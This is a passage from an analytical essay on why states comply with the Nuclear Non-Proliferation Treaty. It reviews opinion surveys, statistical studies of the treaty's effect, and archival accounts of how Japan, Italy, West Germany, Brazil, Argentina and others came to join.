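- 8.4 points for the criticism that the treaty would undermine the norms of the NPT.

Each estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the last two effects could be quite small. The argument about norms, which of the three criticisms comes closest to an appeal to legitimacy, had the smallest estimated effect, while the practical arguments about security and enforcement had the largest. The messages seem to have changed Americans' views of the treaty, but none did much to change how respondents felt about nuclear weapons themselves.

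The same three researchers tested similar arguments in Japan and got a very different result. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, surveyed 1,333 people in August 2019. Of those who read no criticism of the treaty, 75 per cent wanted Japan to join, 17.7 per cent were opposed and the rest were undecided. Support stayed between 72 and 75 per cent whichever argument people read. It did not fall even among those told, falsely, that 74 per cent of people like them opposed the treaty. The survey began on 9 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, which may have made opinion firmer than usual, although other polls also show long-standing opposition to nuclear weapons in Japan.

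The Japanese government had refused to join the treaty despite broad and stable public support for the norm behind it. The government put its alliance with the United States first, since it relies on American nuclear weapons for protection and Washington had pressed it to stay out.

Dutch opinion depended more on what other countries did. In September 2020, 59 per cent of Dutch adults supported joining the ban treaty only if all the nuclear-weapon states joined, 49 per cent supported joining only with other European members of NATO, and 48 per cent supported joining whatever others did. These figures overlap because respondents judged each option separately. Only 13 per cent thought the Netherlands should never join. The nuclear-weapon states have vowed not to join, so in practice the most popular condition lets people approve of the treaty while their country stays out.

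Many people would also like their own country to have nuclear weapons. GlobeScan's *Global Attitudes toward Nuclear Weapons* covers 27 countries without them, where 36 per cent of respondents supported developing them, 37 per cent opposed this and 27 per cent were neutral. Support was highest in Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Indonesia, all non-nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. Opposition was strong in Japan, Italy, Colombia, Argentina and Germany. In many of the countries surveyed, large numbers of people wrongly believed that their country already had nuclear weapons or did not know whether it did, so some of these opinions rest on very little information.

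People can also support a ban on nuclear weapons while wanting their own country to have them. In another survey, conducted in June 2023, strong majorities in all 24 countries supported the ban treaty, yet 69 per cent of South Koreans and 66 per cent of Turks also wanted their governments to acquire nuclear weapons. Both countries are allies under US nuclear protection, and neither has built a bomb. A government can evidently comply with the NPT even when much of its public wants nuclear weapons, which is a problem for any theory that explains compliance by popular belief in the treaty.

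### From players to governments

Governments face much larger stakes than the players did. Tyran and Feld's students earned about $16 on average, and those at Brown about $25. Something worth $2.70 to a student can outweigh the temptation to keep a few points, but that is little evidence that a sense of obligation could outweigh the military value of a bomb. A cooperative player risked losing only a little money to a cheat, while a government that complies when its neighbour cheats may end up facing a nuclear-armed enemy. So whether others are expected to comply could matter even more to states than to students, and approval of the rule could matter less.

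Anonymity may bias the results in the opposite direction. Tyran and Feld had students play once, anonymously, to rule out shame and reputation as reasons for obeying. Governments deal with each other for decades under their own names, and may comply with a weakly enforced rule because they want others to trust them in the future. Detection was also certain in the experiment, but it is not under the NPT.

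Governments also differ from individuals because their decisions pass through ministries, armed forces, a legislature and sometimes an ally, any of which may care more about security or cost than about fairness. Voters can put pressure on a government, but the Japanese case shows how little that may achieve.

The experiments described here varied who chose a rule, who enforced it or which arguments people read. They provide reasonable evidence that consent can improve compliance when penalties are weak, but very little evidence about how governments respond to a treaty with two classes of members, or to an unequal agreement on AI. A closer test would ask officials how much inspection or restriction they would accept under treaties that differ only in how equally they treat their members.

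## Statistical studies of the treaty's effect

Researchers studying whether the NPT restrains states must rely on the historical record of which states joined and when, and which tried to build a bomb, because states were not assigned to the treaty at random.

Even if members pursue nuclear weapons far less often than non-members, the treaty may not be the reason. Governments choose whether to join, and one with no interest in a bomb has little reason to stay out. The resulting distortion is called a selection effect, and a hypothetical treaty shows how large it can be. The treaty is open to 100 states, 20 of which want a bomb. Half of those 20 will start a weapons programme whether or not they join, and the other 80 never will.

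| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| States that want a bomb | 8, of which 4 start a programme | 12, of which 6 start a programme |
| States that don't | 76, of which none do | 4, of which none do |
| All states that start a programme | 4 of 84 (4.8%) | 6 of 16 (37.5%) |

In a hypothetical case where the treaty restrains nobody, non-members are still almost eight times as likely as members to start a programme. The difference disappears when only states that want a bomb are compared, because half of such states start a programme whether or not they are members. Researchers can't make this comparison with real states, because a government that wants a bomb usually hides its intention.

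Danny Bressler's CSIS paper, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, describes several kinds of governments that are counted alike as treaty members. Some never wanted a bomb and joined willingly, to get help with nuclear technology and avoid other countries' scorn. Others planned to build one but joined under pressure from allies, then found that inspections and the threat of sanctions or force had made a bomb unattainable. In other cases, leaders who wanted a bomb inherited a membership they regretted and could not expel the inspectors without revealing their plans. All of these governments have an incentive to claim that they never wanted a bomb.

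The reluctant and regretful members are the ones whose compliance says most about tolerance of unfairness, and the data do not identify them.

### Matching similar states

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tabulated 13 earlier statistical studies of the treaty. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The studies disagree partly because scholars have few weapons programmes to study and cannot be sure when the secret ones began or ended. Kaplow counts nine states that had a weapons programme while they were members, whereas CSIS lists five members that tried to cheat. With so few cases, reclassifying two or three can change a result. The studies are also not independent tests, because they draw on much the same history.

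In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to address the selection effect directly. Using country-years (one country in one year) from 1970 to 2000, they first estimated governments' prior treaty preferences, in effect how likely each was to ratify the NPT given its measurable characteristics. They then matched country-years that were similar on this estimate and on other variables but differed in treaty membership. If two governments seemed equally inclined to join, a difference in their conduct is less likely to come from different prior preferences. Finally, they ran a regression on the matched sample to estimate how membership changed the chance that a state would pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

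They put the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 per cent a year outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. If those rates stayed constant, the chance of at least one attempt in ten years would be:

- outside the treaty, 1 − (1 − 0.0665)^10, or about 50 per cent;
- inside the treaty, 1 − (1 − 0.0114)^10, or about 11 per cent.

This calculation treats each year as an independent chance to start a programme, although real programmes require long preparation. The percentages also do not describe a typical country. If each of today's roughly 185 non-nuclear-weapon states had a 1.14 per cent chance of starting a programme each year, about two would start one annually, far more than actually have. The difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

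Matching can control only for variables that researchers can observe. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledged that they could not account for every relevant variable, and Bressler pointed out that governments have reason to conceal information that would reveal an interest in nuclear weapons. If the states that stayed out of the treaty wanted a bomb more than the members they were compared with did, selection explains part of the nearly sixfold gap. Fuhrmann and Lupu's sensitivity tests indicated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding, but smaller ones could still reduce the estimated effect. Their work is therefore good evidence that the treaty restrained some governments, but weaker evidence of how much.

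Bressler doubts that anyone can do much better. The ideal test would rerun history without the NPT and count the extra nuclear powers. The next best would assign membership by lottery. He calls this kind of problem a "fundamentally unidentified question", a term from the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke. He allows that someone might find an instrumental variable, meaning something that pushed countries into the treaty without otherwise affecting whether they sought a bomb, but it is hard to think of one. Pressure from an ally pushed some states to join, but the same ally would probably have discouraged them from building weapons even without the treaty. More recent data will not help much either, because 51 countries joined in the 1990s, leaving very few outside for comparison.

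Even a perfect estimate of the treaty's effect would not explain how the treaty produced it. A state that joins accepts inspections, which raise p in the compliance inequality, and gains benefits it could lose, which raise M. It may also face a heavier penalty for building a bomb, and it may feel bound by its promise. Any combination of these could produce the gap that Fuhrmann and Lupu found.

### American warheads and the linkage hypothesis

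Tests of the linkage hypothesis, that disarmament raises other states' support for nonproliferation, bear more directly on fairness. In *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, Kroenig (2016) tested for such effects using the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011. He found no evidence that arsenal size was related to whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, to their willingness to give sensitive nuclear help to states without the bomb, or to their votes on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council. The results held when he used other measures of American nuclear weapons and examined various subsamples. In his view, security, economic and political considerations drive these decisions, and the American arsenal explains little.

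This result counts against the view that large arsenals provoke other countries into building their own. It is less convincing as a test of whether unfairness matters. The treaty was not in force for the first 25 of the 67 years Kroenig studied, so the United States was not breaking a treaty promise by keeping its weapons during that time. The size of the US arsenal in any given year is also the same for every other country, which makes its effect hard to separate from those of other changes at the time, above all the end of the Cold War. The five nuclear-weapon states permanently hold five of the Security Council's 15 seats, so its votes record the views of only a few of the governments that feel cheated.

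Jeffrey Knopf, an American political scientist, had already disputed that warhead numbers are the right measure. Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, weighed the arguments for and against the linkage hypothesis and concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support for nonproliferation. In *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013), a summary for policymakers from International Security, he wrote that states without nuclear weapons care more about policies that reveal whether the nuclear-weapon states intend to keep their weapons indefinitely than about warhead numbers. If he is right, a president could retire thousands of old warheads without increasing those states' support for nonproliferation. He thought that American ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would outlaw all nuclear explosions,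 would be an especially strong signal of commitment to disarmament.

Knopf considered fairness the strongest reason to expect a link. Like Tannenwald, he thought some resentful governments would not help strengthen or enforce the treaty, even though the spread of nuclear weapons would be against their interests. Of the outcomes Kroenig examined, only the Security Council votes come close to measuring this, and none of the outcomes records whether a government accepted new inspections.

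Some critics of the linkage hypothesis fear the reverse effect, that American disarmament would frighten allies into building their own weapons. A research project led by Knopf found that allies judge American promises of protection mainly by the quality of the relationship and the extent of defence cooperation, and tend not to focus on the size of the arsenal. If so, arsenal size is a poor measure for testing either the hypothesis or the reverse effect.

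Still, Knopf compared arguments and did not measure an effect, and he expected the effect to be modest. His version of the hypothesis is also harder to refute than the one Kroenig tested, because intentions are harder to observe than warheads. If researchers find that a disarmament step had no effect, defenders of the hypothesis can reply that other governments did not think the step was sincere.

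Both sides can easily find support in the history of the 1990s. Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, recalls that Iran and North Korea accelerated their secret programmes in the 1990s and 2000s while Washington and Moscow were reducing their arsenals. Yet the 1990s also brought the treaty's indefinite extension and the Additional Protocol. He finds no direct evidence that progress in arms control changes who seeks a bomb or creates support for repairing the rules. He does think governments withhold support for stricter rules as leverage to obtain disarmament. That looks like the behaviour Knopf expected, but a government can use a grievance as leverage without feeling it deeply.

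### The record of other members

Kaplow's theory is that states comply if they expect enough others to do so. It does not concern American warheads, and his statistical test left out the weapons of all five nuclear-weapon states. He used data on the treaty's other members from 1968 to 2010, and for each year he calculated the change over the previous three years in the number of members with a weapons programme. He tested whether a member was more likely to have a programme when this trend was getting worse, allowing for its wealth, recent wars, alliances, form of government and access to nuclear technology, and for whether a rival was seeking or already had the bomb.

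Each additional violator in the three-year trend roughly doubled the odds that a member had a programme. This made little difference for most members, because their risk was already tiny. Among those at high risk, a change from a slightly improving trend to a slightly worsening one was associated with a rise of about 25 percentage points in the probability of pursuing a weapon. The trend had no significant effect when few members were under full inspection, as his theory predicts.

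The measure counts a government that starts a programme as a violator, so that government helps to create the bad trend to which it is supposedly reacting. One of Kaplow's checks avoids this problem by counting only violations outside a state's own region, and the relationship still held. This check also makes it less likely that he was merely observing neighbours arming against each other.

Secrecy is another difficulty, since a government cannot react to a programme it doesn't know about. Kaplow first assumed that states without a nuclear-armed ally knew nothing about another country's programme for its first five years, then assumed the same of poorer states. The relationship held under both assumptions. Some shared cause may still have led several governments to seek the bomb in the same years, which is difficult to rule out with so few violators.

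Kaplow also found that members were about 10 percentage points less likely than non-members to seek nuclear weapons when the treaty's record was improving, but more than 25 points more likely when it was getting worse. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate may therefore be an average over periods when the treaty restrained its members and periods when it did not.

He also found that members with a nuclear-armed ally were more likely to have a weapons programme than members without one, although the ally's protection should have made a bomb less necessary. This is probably a selection effect, in which governments that feel threatened look for both allies and weapons, rather than evidence that alliances cause proliferation.

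### The threat of sanctions

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that American sanctions' poor record of stopping weapons programmes already under way is misleading, because it leaves out the programmes that governments were deterred from starting. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. The threat deterred leaders whose countries depended on the United States for their economy or security, because they could expect to lose a great deal by seeking a bomb. Those who went ahead anyway led isolated, inward-looking regimes with less to lose, and sanctions failed to stop them.

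Miller supported the argument with a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. Kaplow's data also show a decline, though a less clear-cut one, with four programmes starting or restarting in the 1980s and Syria's in 2001. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller concluded that the deterrent effect of sanctions largely accounts for the decline.

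Miller found that, after the sanctions policy began, states that depended on the United States were less likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. This is stronger evidence of the policy's effect than timing alone, because exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls in the same decade and the treaty was gaining members. A change that affected all countries alike would not explain the difference between dependent states and others. The finding is the best statistical support in this section for the view that power decides compliance, because it connects restraint to what a particular government stood to lose.

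Miller writes that dependent governments are also more likely to be sensitive to norms that the United States promotes, so he does not claim that they respond only to fear. A government that relies on Washington may hold back because it expects punishment, or because years of cooperation have persuaded its officials that nuclear weapons should not spread. Dependence on the United States would predict restraint in either case. It may also have made some governments more likely to join the treaty, so part of the restraint that Fuhrmann and Lupu attribute to membership could be due to American pressure.

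### The missing measure of fairness

None of these researchers measured whether governments thought the treaty was fair, and as Hurd warns, different motives can produce the same behaviour. The statistics are reasonable evidence that membership and restraint go together, and that the treaty causes some of the restraint. But they cannot show whether governments complied because they thought the treaty was fair enough or despite thinking it unfair.

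To separate them, a researcher would need to know what each government thought of the treaty before it decided what to do about weapons and inspections. Speeches at review conferences are unreliable evidence of this, because a government that uses its grievance as leverage will exaggerate it, while one protected by an ally's nuclear weapons may prefer to say nothing. Officials' private correspondence is a better guide, but it survives in usable form for only a few countries.

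## Why states without nuclear weapons joined and stayed

Cables, minutes and letters from the 1960s onwards show how some governments decided to join the NPT, and officials' private reasons sometimes differed from their public ones. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, sorts scholars' explanations into five camps: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on membership, and domestic politics. Explanations based on fairness fall mostly in the norms camp. Herzog stresses that several causes can operate at once, which makes it hard to say how much any one mattered.

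The governments that hesitated are the most informative. Ireland signed and ratified the treaty on the day it opened for signature, according to NTI's membership list. Others signed but waited years to ratify, the step that bound them.

| State | Signed | Ratified | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | February 1970 | January 1973 | 2 years 11 months |
| West Germany | November 1969 | May 1975 | 5 years 5 months |
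| Italy | January 1969 | May 1975 | 6 years 3 months |
| Japan | February 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 4 months |
| South Korea | July 1968 | April 1975 | 6 years 10 months |
| Switzerland | November 1969 | March 1977 | 7 years 3 months |
| Indonesia | March 1970 | July 1979 | 9 years 4 months |
| Egypt | July 1968 | February 1981 | 12 years 8 months |

A government that waits six years and bargains over its terms probably thinks it will lose something by joining. The selection effect therefore distorts these cases less than it distorts the membership figures. But governments also delayed because of inspection talks, divided ruling parties and doubts about their neighbours, so a long wait does not prove a grievance about fairness.

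### Japan's public and private reasons

In *Slow but Successful US Promotion of the NPT*, a chapter of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, Gibbons (2022) argues that American diplomacy was decisive in bringing Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba into the treaty. She theorizes that how the United States persuades a state depends on how "embedded" that state is in the American-led international order. A close partner needs only a request from a diplomat, more distant states require personal appeals from American leaders or material rewards, and adversaries face threats. She tests this theory against explanations based on security, fairness and domestic economics.

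When Japan signed in 1970, its government complained that the treaty allowed only the existing nuclear powers to have nuclear weapons, and said those powers should end this discrimination by disarming. It also wanted inspections that would not put its nuclear industry at a disadvantage. An Australian diplomatic cable, *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, records a Japanese request for inspectors to simplify and mechanise their work as far as practical.

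Japan said publicly that it would ratify once the nuclear powers had made efforts to disarm. The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008) reports that declassified papers give a different reason, the government's wish to avoid upsetting hawks in the ruling party who favoured a Japanese bomb. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato had told President Nixon in January 1972 that only the question of inspections was holding up ratification.

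Nixon was in no hurry for Japan to join either. O'Mahoney (2020) found in *The smiling Buddha effect* that Nixon told Sato Japan could take its time over the treaty to keep any potential enemy worried, then asked him to forget the remark. His adviser Henry Kissinger privately repeated the message in 1972 and 1973, while the State Department was still half-heartedly recommending ratification. Japanese opponents of the treaty used this to argue that Washington did not really want Japan to join.

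American policy changed after India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. US officials began to suggest that Japan's supply of nuclear fuel and technology would be more secure if Japan ratified the treaty. The argument was weak at first, because the United States had just offered reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified. It became more convincing when the United States attached stricter inspection terms to those offers, the deals stalled, and the main exporting countries began to coordinate their controls. President Ford and Kissinger also assured Tokyo that they wanted Japan to ratify, and Japan did so in June 1976.

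By then Japan had negotiated inspection terms comparable to those of Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency. This gave it equal treatment with its European competitors, though not with the five nuclear-weapon states. Japan had also received stronger American defence assurances. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, Gibbons counts security as a reason for joining only if a state joined because its neighbours or adversaries did. Herzog's 2023 review of the book finds this test too narrow because it leaves out such assurances.

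### Canadian pressure on Italy and South Korea

Canada pressed countries to ratify the treaty more bluntly than the United States did. Because India had made the plutonium for its test in a reactor that Canada supplied, Canada refused new nuclear deals with countries that had not ratified. O'Mahoney shows that in March 1975 Canada told Italy it would seriously consider supplying uranium only after Italy ratified. American officials hinted that loans for Italian power stations might also depend on ratification. Italy tried to get the same inspection arrangements without joining, failed, and ratified within two months of the Canadian warning. Prime Minister Aldo Moro explained privately that Italy's uranium suppliers had made ratification a condition.

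O'Mahoney's chronology suggests that Canadian pressure led South Korea to ratify the treaty, although many scholars credit the United States. Sukin's 2023 review of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, for example, points to American threats to withdraw military support. But in January 1975 the Canadian foreign minister wrote that Canada would sell South Korea a reactor only if it ratified. By 26 February Korean officials had told the Canadian embassy that President Park had decided to do so, nine days before a US senator proposed delaying a loan for another reactor. The Korean weapons programme continued until December 1976, so pressure led South Korea to join the treaty well before it led the country to comply.

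As a non-nuclear-weapon state, Canada was disadvantaged by the treaty, but it still enforced it at some risk to its own exports. That is difficult to explain if the treaty's inequality leads members to withhold their help. It also doesn't fit an account in which only the superpowers enforce the treaty.

### Alliance protection and trade in West Germany

West German politicians attacked the draft treaty. In 1967 Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger accused the two superpowers of "atomic complicity", and the conservative leader Franz Josef Strauss compared the treaty to the peace imposed at Versailles. West German industry worried that international inspectors would learn its commercial secrets while plants in the nuclear-weapon states stayed closed to inspection.

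When West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969, its government set out its terms in a diplomatic note, reproduced in *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020) by IALANA, an association of lawyers opposed to nuclear arms. The government said it understood that the treaty would apply to West Germany "in the same way" as to other members, and that it assumed NATO or an equivalent system would continue to protect the country.

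Both concerns were partly addressed. The United States had offered in 1967 to open its civilian nuclear plants to inspection, which reduced the commercial disadvantage, and a 1973 agreement gave Euratom's inspectors a large part of the work in member countries. West Germany's allies continued to protect it. Domestic politics also mattered, since West Germany signed about five weeks after Willy Brandt's new government took office.

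American pressure does not explain the timing of ratification. Nixon had ruled out "arm twisting" in 1969, particularly of West Germany. O'Mahoney notes that the West German parliament approved the treaty before India's test changed American policy. But security and pressure are hard to separate in West Germany's case, because the country depended on American troops for its defence and its government could see, without an explicit threat, that a nuclear programme might damage the alliance.

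### Australia, Switzerland and other states' restraint

Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, objects that American pressure does not easily explain changes in membership patterns over time. He argues that states joined when the treaty seemed likely to restrain others. They judged this from the number of members, the strength of inspections and enforcement, and past cooperation. He illustrates the argument with archival studies of Australia and Switzerland and tests it on membership data.

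In 1968 Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, told the American secretary of state that Australia could not rely on American nuclear weapons if someone attacked it. When his government signed the treaty two years later, it said it wanted to be sure the treaty had enough support before ratifying it. That is the sort of condition Kaplow's theory predicts. But a new Labor government ratified the treaty, within two months of winning the December 1972 election, so the change of party explains the date better than a change in the treaty's prospects.

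Switzerland had no nuclear-armed ally to protect it. In 1967 it complained about fairness, warning the treaty's drafters that states without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. The superpowers' arsenals were still very large when Switzerland ratified in 1977, but its neighbours West Germany and Italy had joined in 1975. The Swiss case is therefore better evidence that states without nuclear weapons cared about reciprocity among themselves than that they resented the nuclear powers.

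Kaplow's and Gibbons's explanations can both be right about the same events. In Japan, India's test strengthened the treaty's opponents, partly because it suggested that restraint was collapsing everywhere. Tighter export controls eased that fear but also threatened Japan's own supplies. Pressure on one country could also reassure others. Gibbons thinks earlier Japanese ratification could have led other governments to consider joining sooner.

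### Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba

Gibbons considers American diplomacy decisive in Indonesia too, but finds that security concerns contributed to the delay of more than nine years. Egypt signed on the first day but delayed ratification because Israel had not joined. It ratified in 1981, although Israel still had not joined, and within months signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Egypt also had an interest in American military aid, which Herzog's review counts as a security motive.

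Egypt dropped its main condition when it joined, but it continued to complain about the nuclear-weapon states. In its statement on ratification, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, Egypt said that only a political decision by those states stood in the way of a permanent test ban, and it appealed to them to end the arms race.

Cuba rejected the treaty for more than three decades. In May 2002 John Bolton, a senior American official, accused it of developing biological weapons, while Washington was threatening Iraq over similar charges. Cuba announced that September that it would join. Gibbons infers that Cuba feared an attack. Shaw (2022) observes in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony* that North Korea responded to American hostility in the opposite way.

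In *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), a set of reviews of Gibbons's book with her reply, the Belgian political scientist Tom Sauer sees no clear evidence for that inference and points out that Cuba had energy problems and was exploring nuclear power. Gibbons replies that governments very rarely admit to giving in to an adversary, and that Cuba waived an exemption from inspections and soon held civil defence drills. Her explanation is plausible, but it depends mainly on timing.

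Sauer counts seven of Gibbons's eleven cases as successes for the United States and three as failures, with Cuba doubtful. Nicholas Miller, whose work on sanctions supports the enforcement view, accepts most of her argument but thinks she underestimates coercion, because much of what she classes as diplomacy looks to him like an implied threat, even against friendly countries. Gibbons largely concedes this and suggests that Washington coerces its partners in private and its adversaries in public. That makes American power more important, and free consent less so, than her book proposed.

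### Giving up weapons in South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa had six finished bombs when President F. W. de Klerk's government decided to dismantle them. De Klerk revealed them in 1993, two years after the country had joined the treaty. He said that the strategic need for a deterrent had weakened as Cuban troops left Angola and the Cold War ended, and that the bombs had become an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. The white government may also have wanted to keep the bombs from its successors. In 1990 its foreign minister had said that South Africa would join only if other states in southern Africa made an equal commitment, and Zambia and Tanzania joined shortly before South Africa did.

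Ukraine became independent in 1991 with about 1,900 Soviet long-range warheads on its territory, although Moscow kept control of their launch. Its leaders promised in 1992 to join the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state, but its parliament then demanded compensation and security guarantees. Under a January 1994 agreement, Ukraine sent the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel. It joined the treaty that December, and the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which they pledged to respect Ukraine's borders but did not commit to defend it.

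Michal Onderco, a political scientist who has written a history of the 1995 extension, argues in the roundtable that European pressure also helped persuade Ukraine. Ukraine had mainly wanted money and security in return, and it received the money more reliably than the security. Russia broke its pledge by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading on a larger scale in 2022.

### The 1995 extension

The treaty's first 25 years ended in 1995, and its members had to decide how long to extend it. The United States, Britain and Russia had chosen early on to seek indefinite extension, which most experts thought unlikely. Indonesia and several other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, wanted renewable 25-year periods. At the 1990 conference, Mexico had led an attempt to make extension conditional on progress on a test ban.

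American officials made thousands of approaches to other governments and enlisted every US ambassador in a member country. They also arranged flights and hotel rooms in New York for delegates from Pacific island states. The negotiator Thomas Graham travelled from capital to capital. Shaw explains that he did this partly to tie UN ambassadors, who normally have wide discretion, to positions their governments had considered. Gibbons (2022), in *The Hard-Fought Battle for NPT Extension*, describes the United States as using all its tools of persuasion, varied according to its relationship with each country. European governments also campaigned for extension.

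South Africa's position was especially important because the country had given up its own bombs and its new democratic government had great moral standing. It supported indefinite extension together with a set of principles on disarmament, and the Non-Aligned Movement failed to agree on an alternative. Craig and colleagues recount that Gibbons credits American diplomacy with splitting South Africa from Indonesia. Miller reads Gibbons's evidence as showing that this diplomacy included threats to South Africa and Egypt.

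By early May more than a hundred members had co-sponsored a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension, enough to win a vote. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid a vote that would expose the division, so he assembled a package which members adopted without one. Alongside the extension, it contained:

- a stronger review process, with preparatory meetings before each five-yearly conference;
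- a statement of principles, which called for a test-ban treaty by the end of 1996, early negotiations on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals;
- a resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia, calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

The resolution helped persuade Egypt and other Arab states to go along with the extension, though it fell well short of what Egypt wanted. Their chief complaint was that Israel remained outside the treaty. Gibbons concludes that the non-nuclear-weapon states received no legally binding commitments in exchange for the extension. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has not entered into force. Talks on weapons material have produced no treaty, and the Middle Eastern zone has not been established.

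Many governments gave up a date at which they could bargain when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. That date was useful only if they could credibly threaten to let the treaty lapse, and many of them would have suffered if it had lapsed, because the treaty also restrained their neighbours. Extension was also easier to accept because Washington and Moscow were cutting their arsenals, and France and China had joined the treaty in 1992. Once a majority supported indefinite extension, the governments that disagreed could no longer prevent it, and accepting a package was better for them than losing a vote and getting nothing.

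Onderco emphasises this common interest, writing that the regime reflects "a broader consensus" and that without European help the United States would have struggled to persuade many countries to extend the treaty indefinitely. Miller sees more coercion. Sauer notes that the United States never convinced Indonesia or Egypt, which suggests that persuasion worked on some governments and pressure on others. Most states in the majority probably wanted the treaty to continue, while the strongest critics gave way because they were isolated.

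The critics' grievance did win concessions from the nuclear-weapon states, though these were largely promises. Gibbons finds little evidence that earlier promises to disarm brought states into the treaty, but she still recommends more disarmament now. She finds it hard to imagine members agreeing on further reforms without it, particularly as American power declines. Miller asks why disarmament should start to matter when it mattered so little before. Gibbons answers that frustration has grown since the Cold War. She may be right, but her historical cases cannot confirm it.

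### The limits of the archives

Onderco observes that Gibbons relied mostly on American documents, which often leave out the views of the countries Washington was trying to persuade. O'Mahoney's work has the same problem to some extent. The Canadian embassy in Seoul concluded that Canadian pressure had largely decided the matter, but diplomats have an interest in reporting success, and Korean officials who wanted a reactor from Canada had good reason to tell the Canadians that their pressure had worked.

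Officials may also tailor their private explanations to their audience. Japan's government presented a problem within its own party as a principled stand on disarmament. A leader who privately favours a treaty can instead blame foreign pressure to get it past opponents at home. Moro may have been doing this in his remark about uranium suppliers, though the suppliers' demands were real. Japanese supporters of ratification asked for some of the pressure that their government later faced. They told American officials that the risk to fuel supplies was their main argument, and a Japanese diplomat said that even a low-key word from Ford would be "crucial".

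## How Brazil and Argentina went from critics to members

Brazil and Argentina stayed outside the NPT for more than 25 years, saying that it discriminated against them, and both built nuclear plants that the IAEA had no right to inspect. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, although the treaty's text had not changed since 1968 and Brazil's government still thought it unfair.

*The role of Brazil in multilateral disarmament efforts* (Duarte, 2017) is an insider's account of Brazil's decisions. Duarte is a Brazilian diplomat who presided over the treaty's 2005 review conference, so he knows the subject well but has reason to present his government's motives favorably.

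### Objections to the treaty and plants outside it

Brazil took part in drafting the treaty as one of eight countries on the disarmament committee in Geneva that belonged to neither Cold War alliance. Most of the eight wanted a firmer duty to disarm. Brazil objected that the draft divided the world into two fixed categories of nations. It also wanted developing countries to keep the right to set off "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use to dig canals or extract oil from shale. The American and Soviet co-chairmen accepted some of the eight countries' amendments and rejected others. When the committee could not agree, the co-chairmen bypassed its consensus rule and sent the draft to the UN General Assembly themselves.

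Brazil's complaint was therefore based on both principle and self-interest from the start. If a government dislikes its unequal status and also wants a technology the treaty forbids, it has an obvious reason to talk mainly about status.

In the mid-1970s West Germany agreed to build eight nuclear power plants in Brazil and to help it enrich uranium. American opposition, especially under President Carter, and a shortage of money delayed the work. By slowing Brazil's imports, the United States also gave it a reason to develop enrichment itself. Brazil's government then set up a "parallel" programme under the three armed services, which covered enrichment and a reactor for a submarine, and by 1987 the country could enrich uranium on its own. Argentina built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia and began a reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires.

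Duarte denies that Brazil and Argentina ever raced each other for a bomb, and says that recent studies of declassified documents generally support him. Still, President Fernando Collor's 1990 announcement that Brazil would not pursue research into nuclear explosives suggests that some people had been considering it.

### From shared resistance to shared inspectors

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | Brazil and Argentina settle a dispute over dams on their shared rivers |
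| May 1980 | Their military governments sign a nuclear cooperation agreement |
| November 1983 | Argentina's military government announces that it can enrich uranium |
| December 1983 | Raúl Alfonsín, an elected civilian, becomes president of Argentina |
| March 1985 | Civilian rule returns to Brazil under José Sarney |
| September 1987 | Sarney announces that Brazil can enrich uranium |
| July 1991 | The two countries agree to create ABACC, a joint inspection agency |
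| December 1991 | They sign an agreement for full IAEA safeguards |
| March 1994 | The safeguards agreement enters into force |
| February 1995 | Argentina joins the NPT |
| May 1995 | NPT members extend the treaty indefinitely |
| September 1998 | Brazil joins the NPT |

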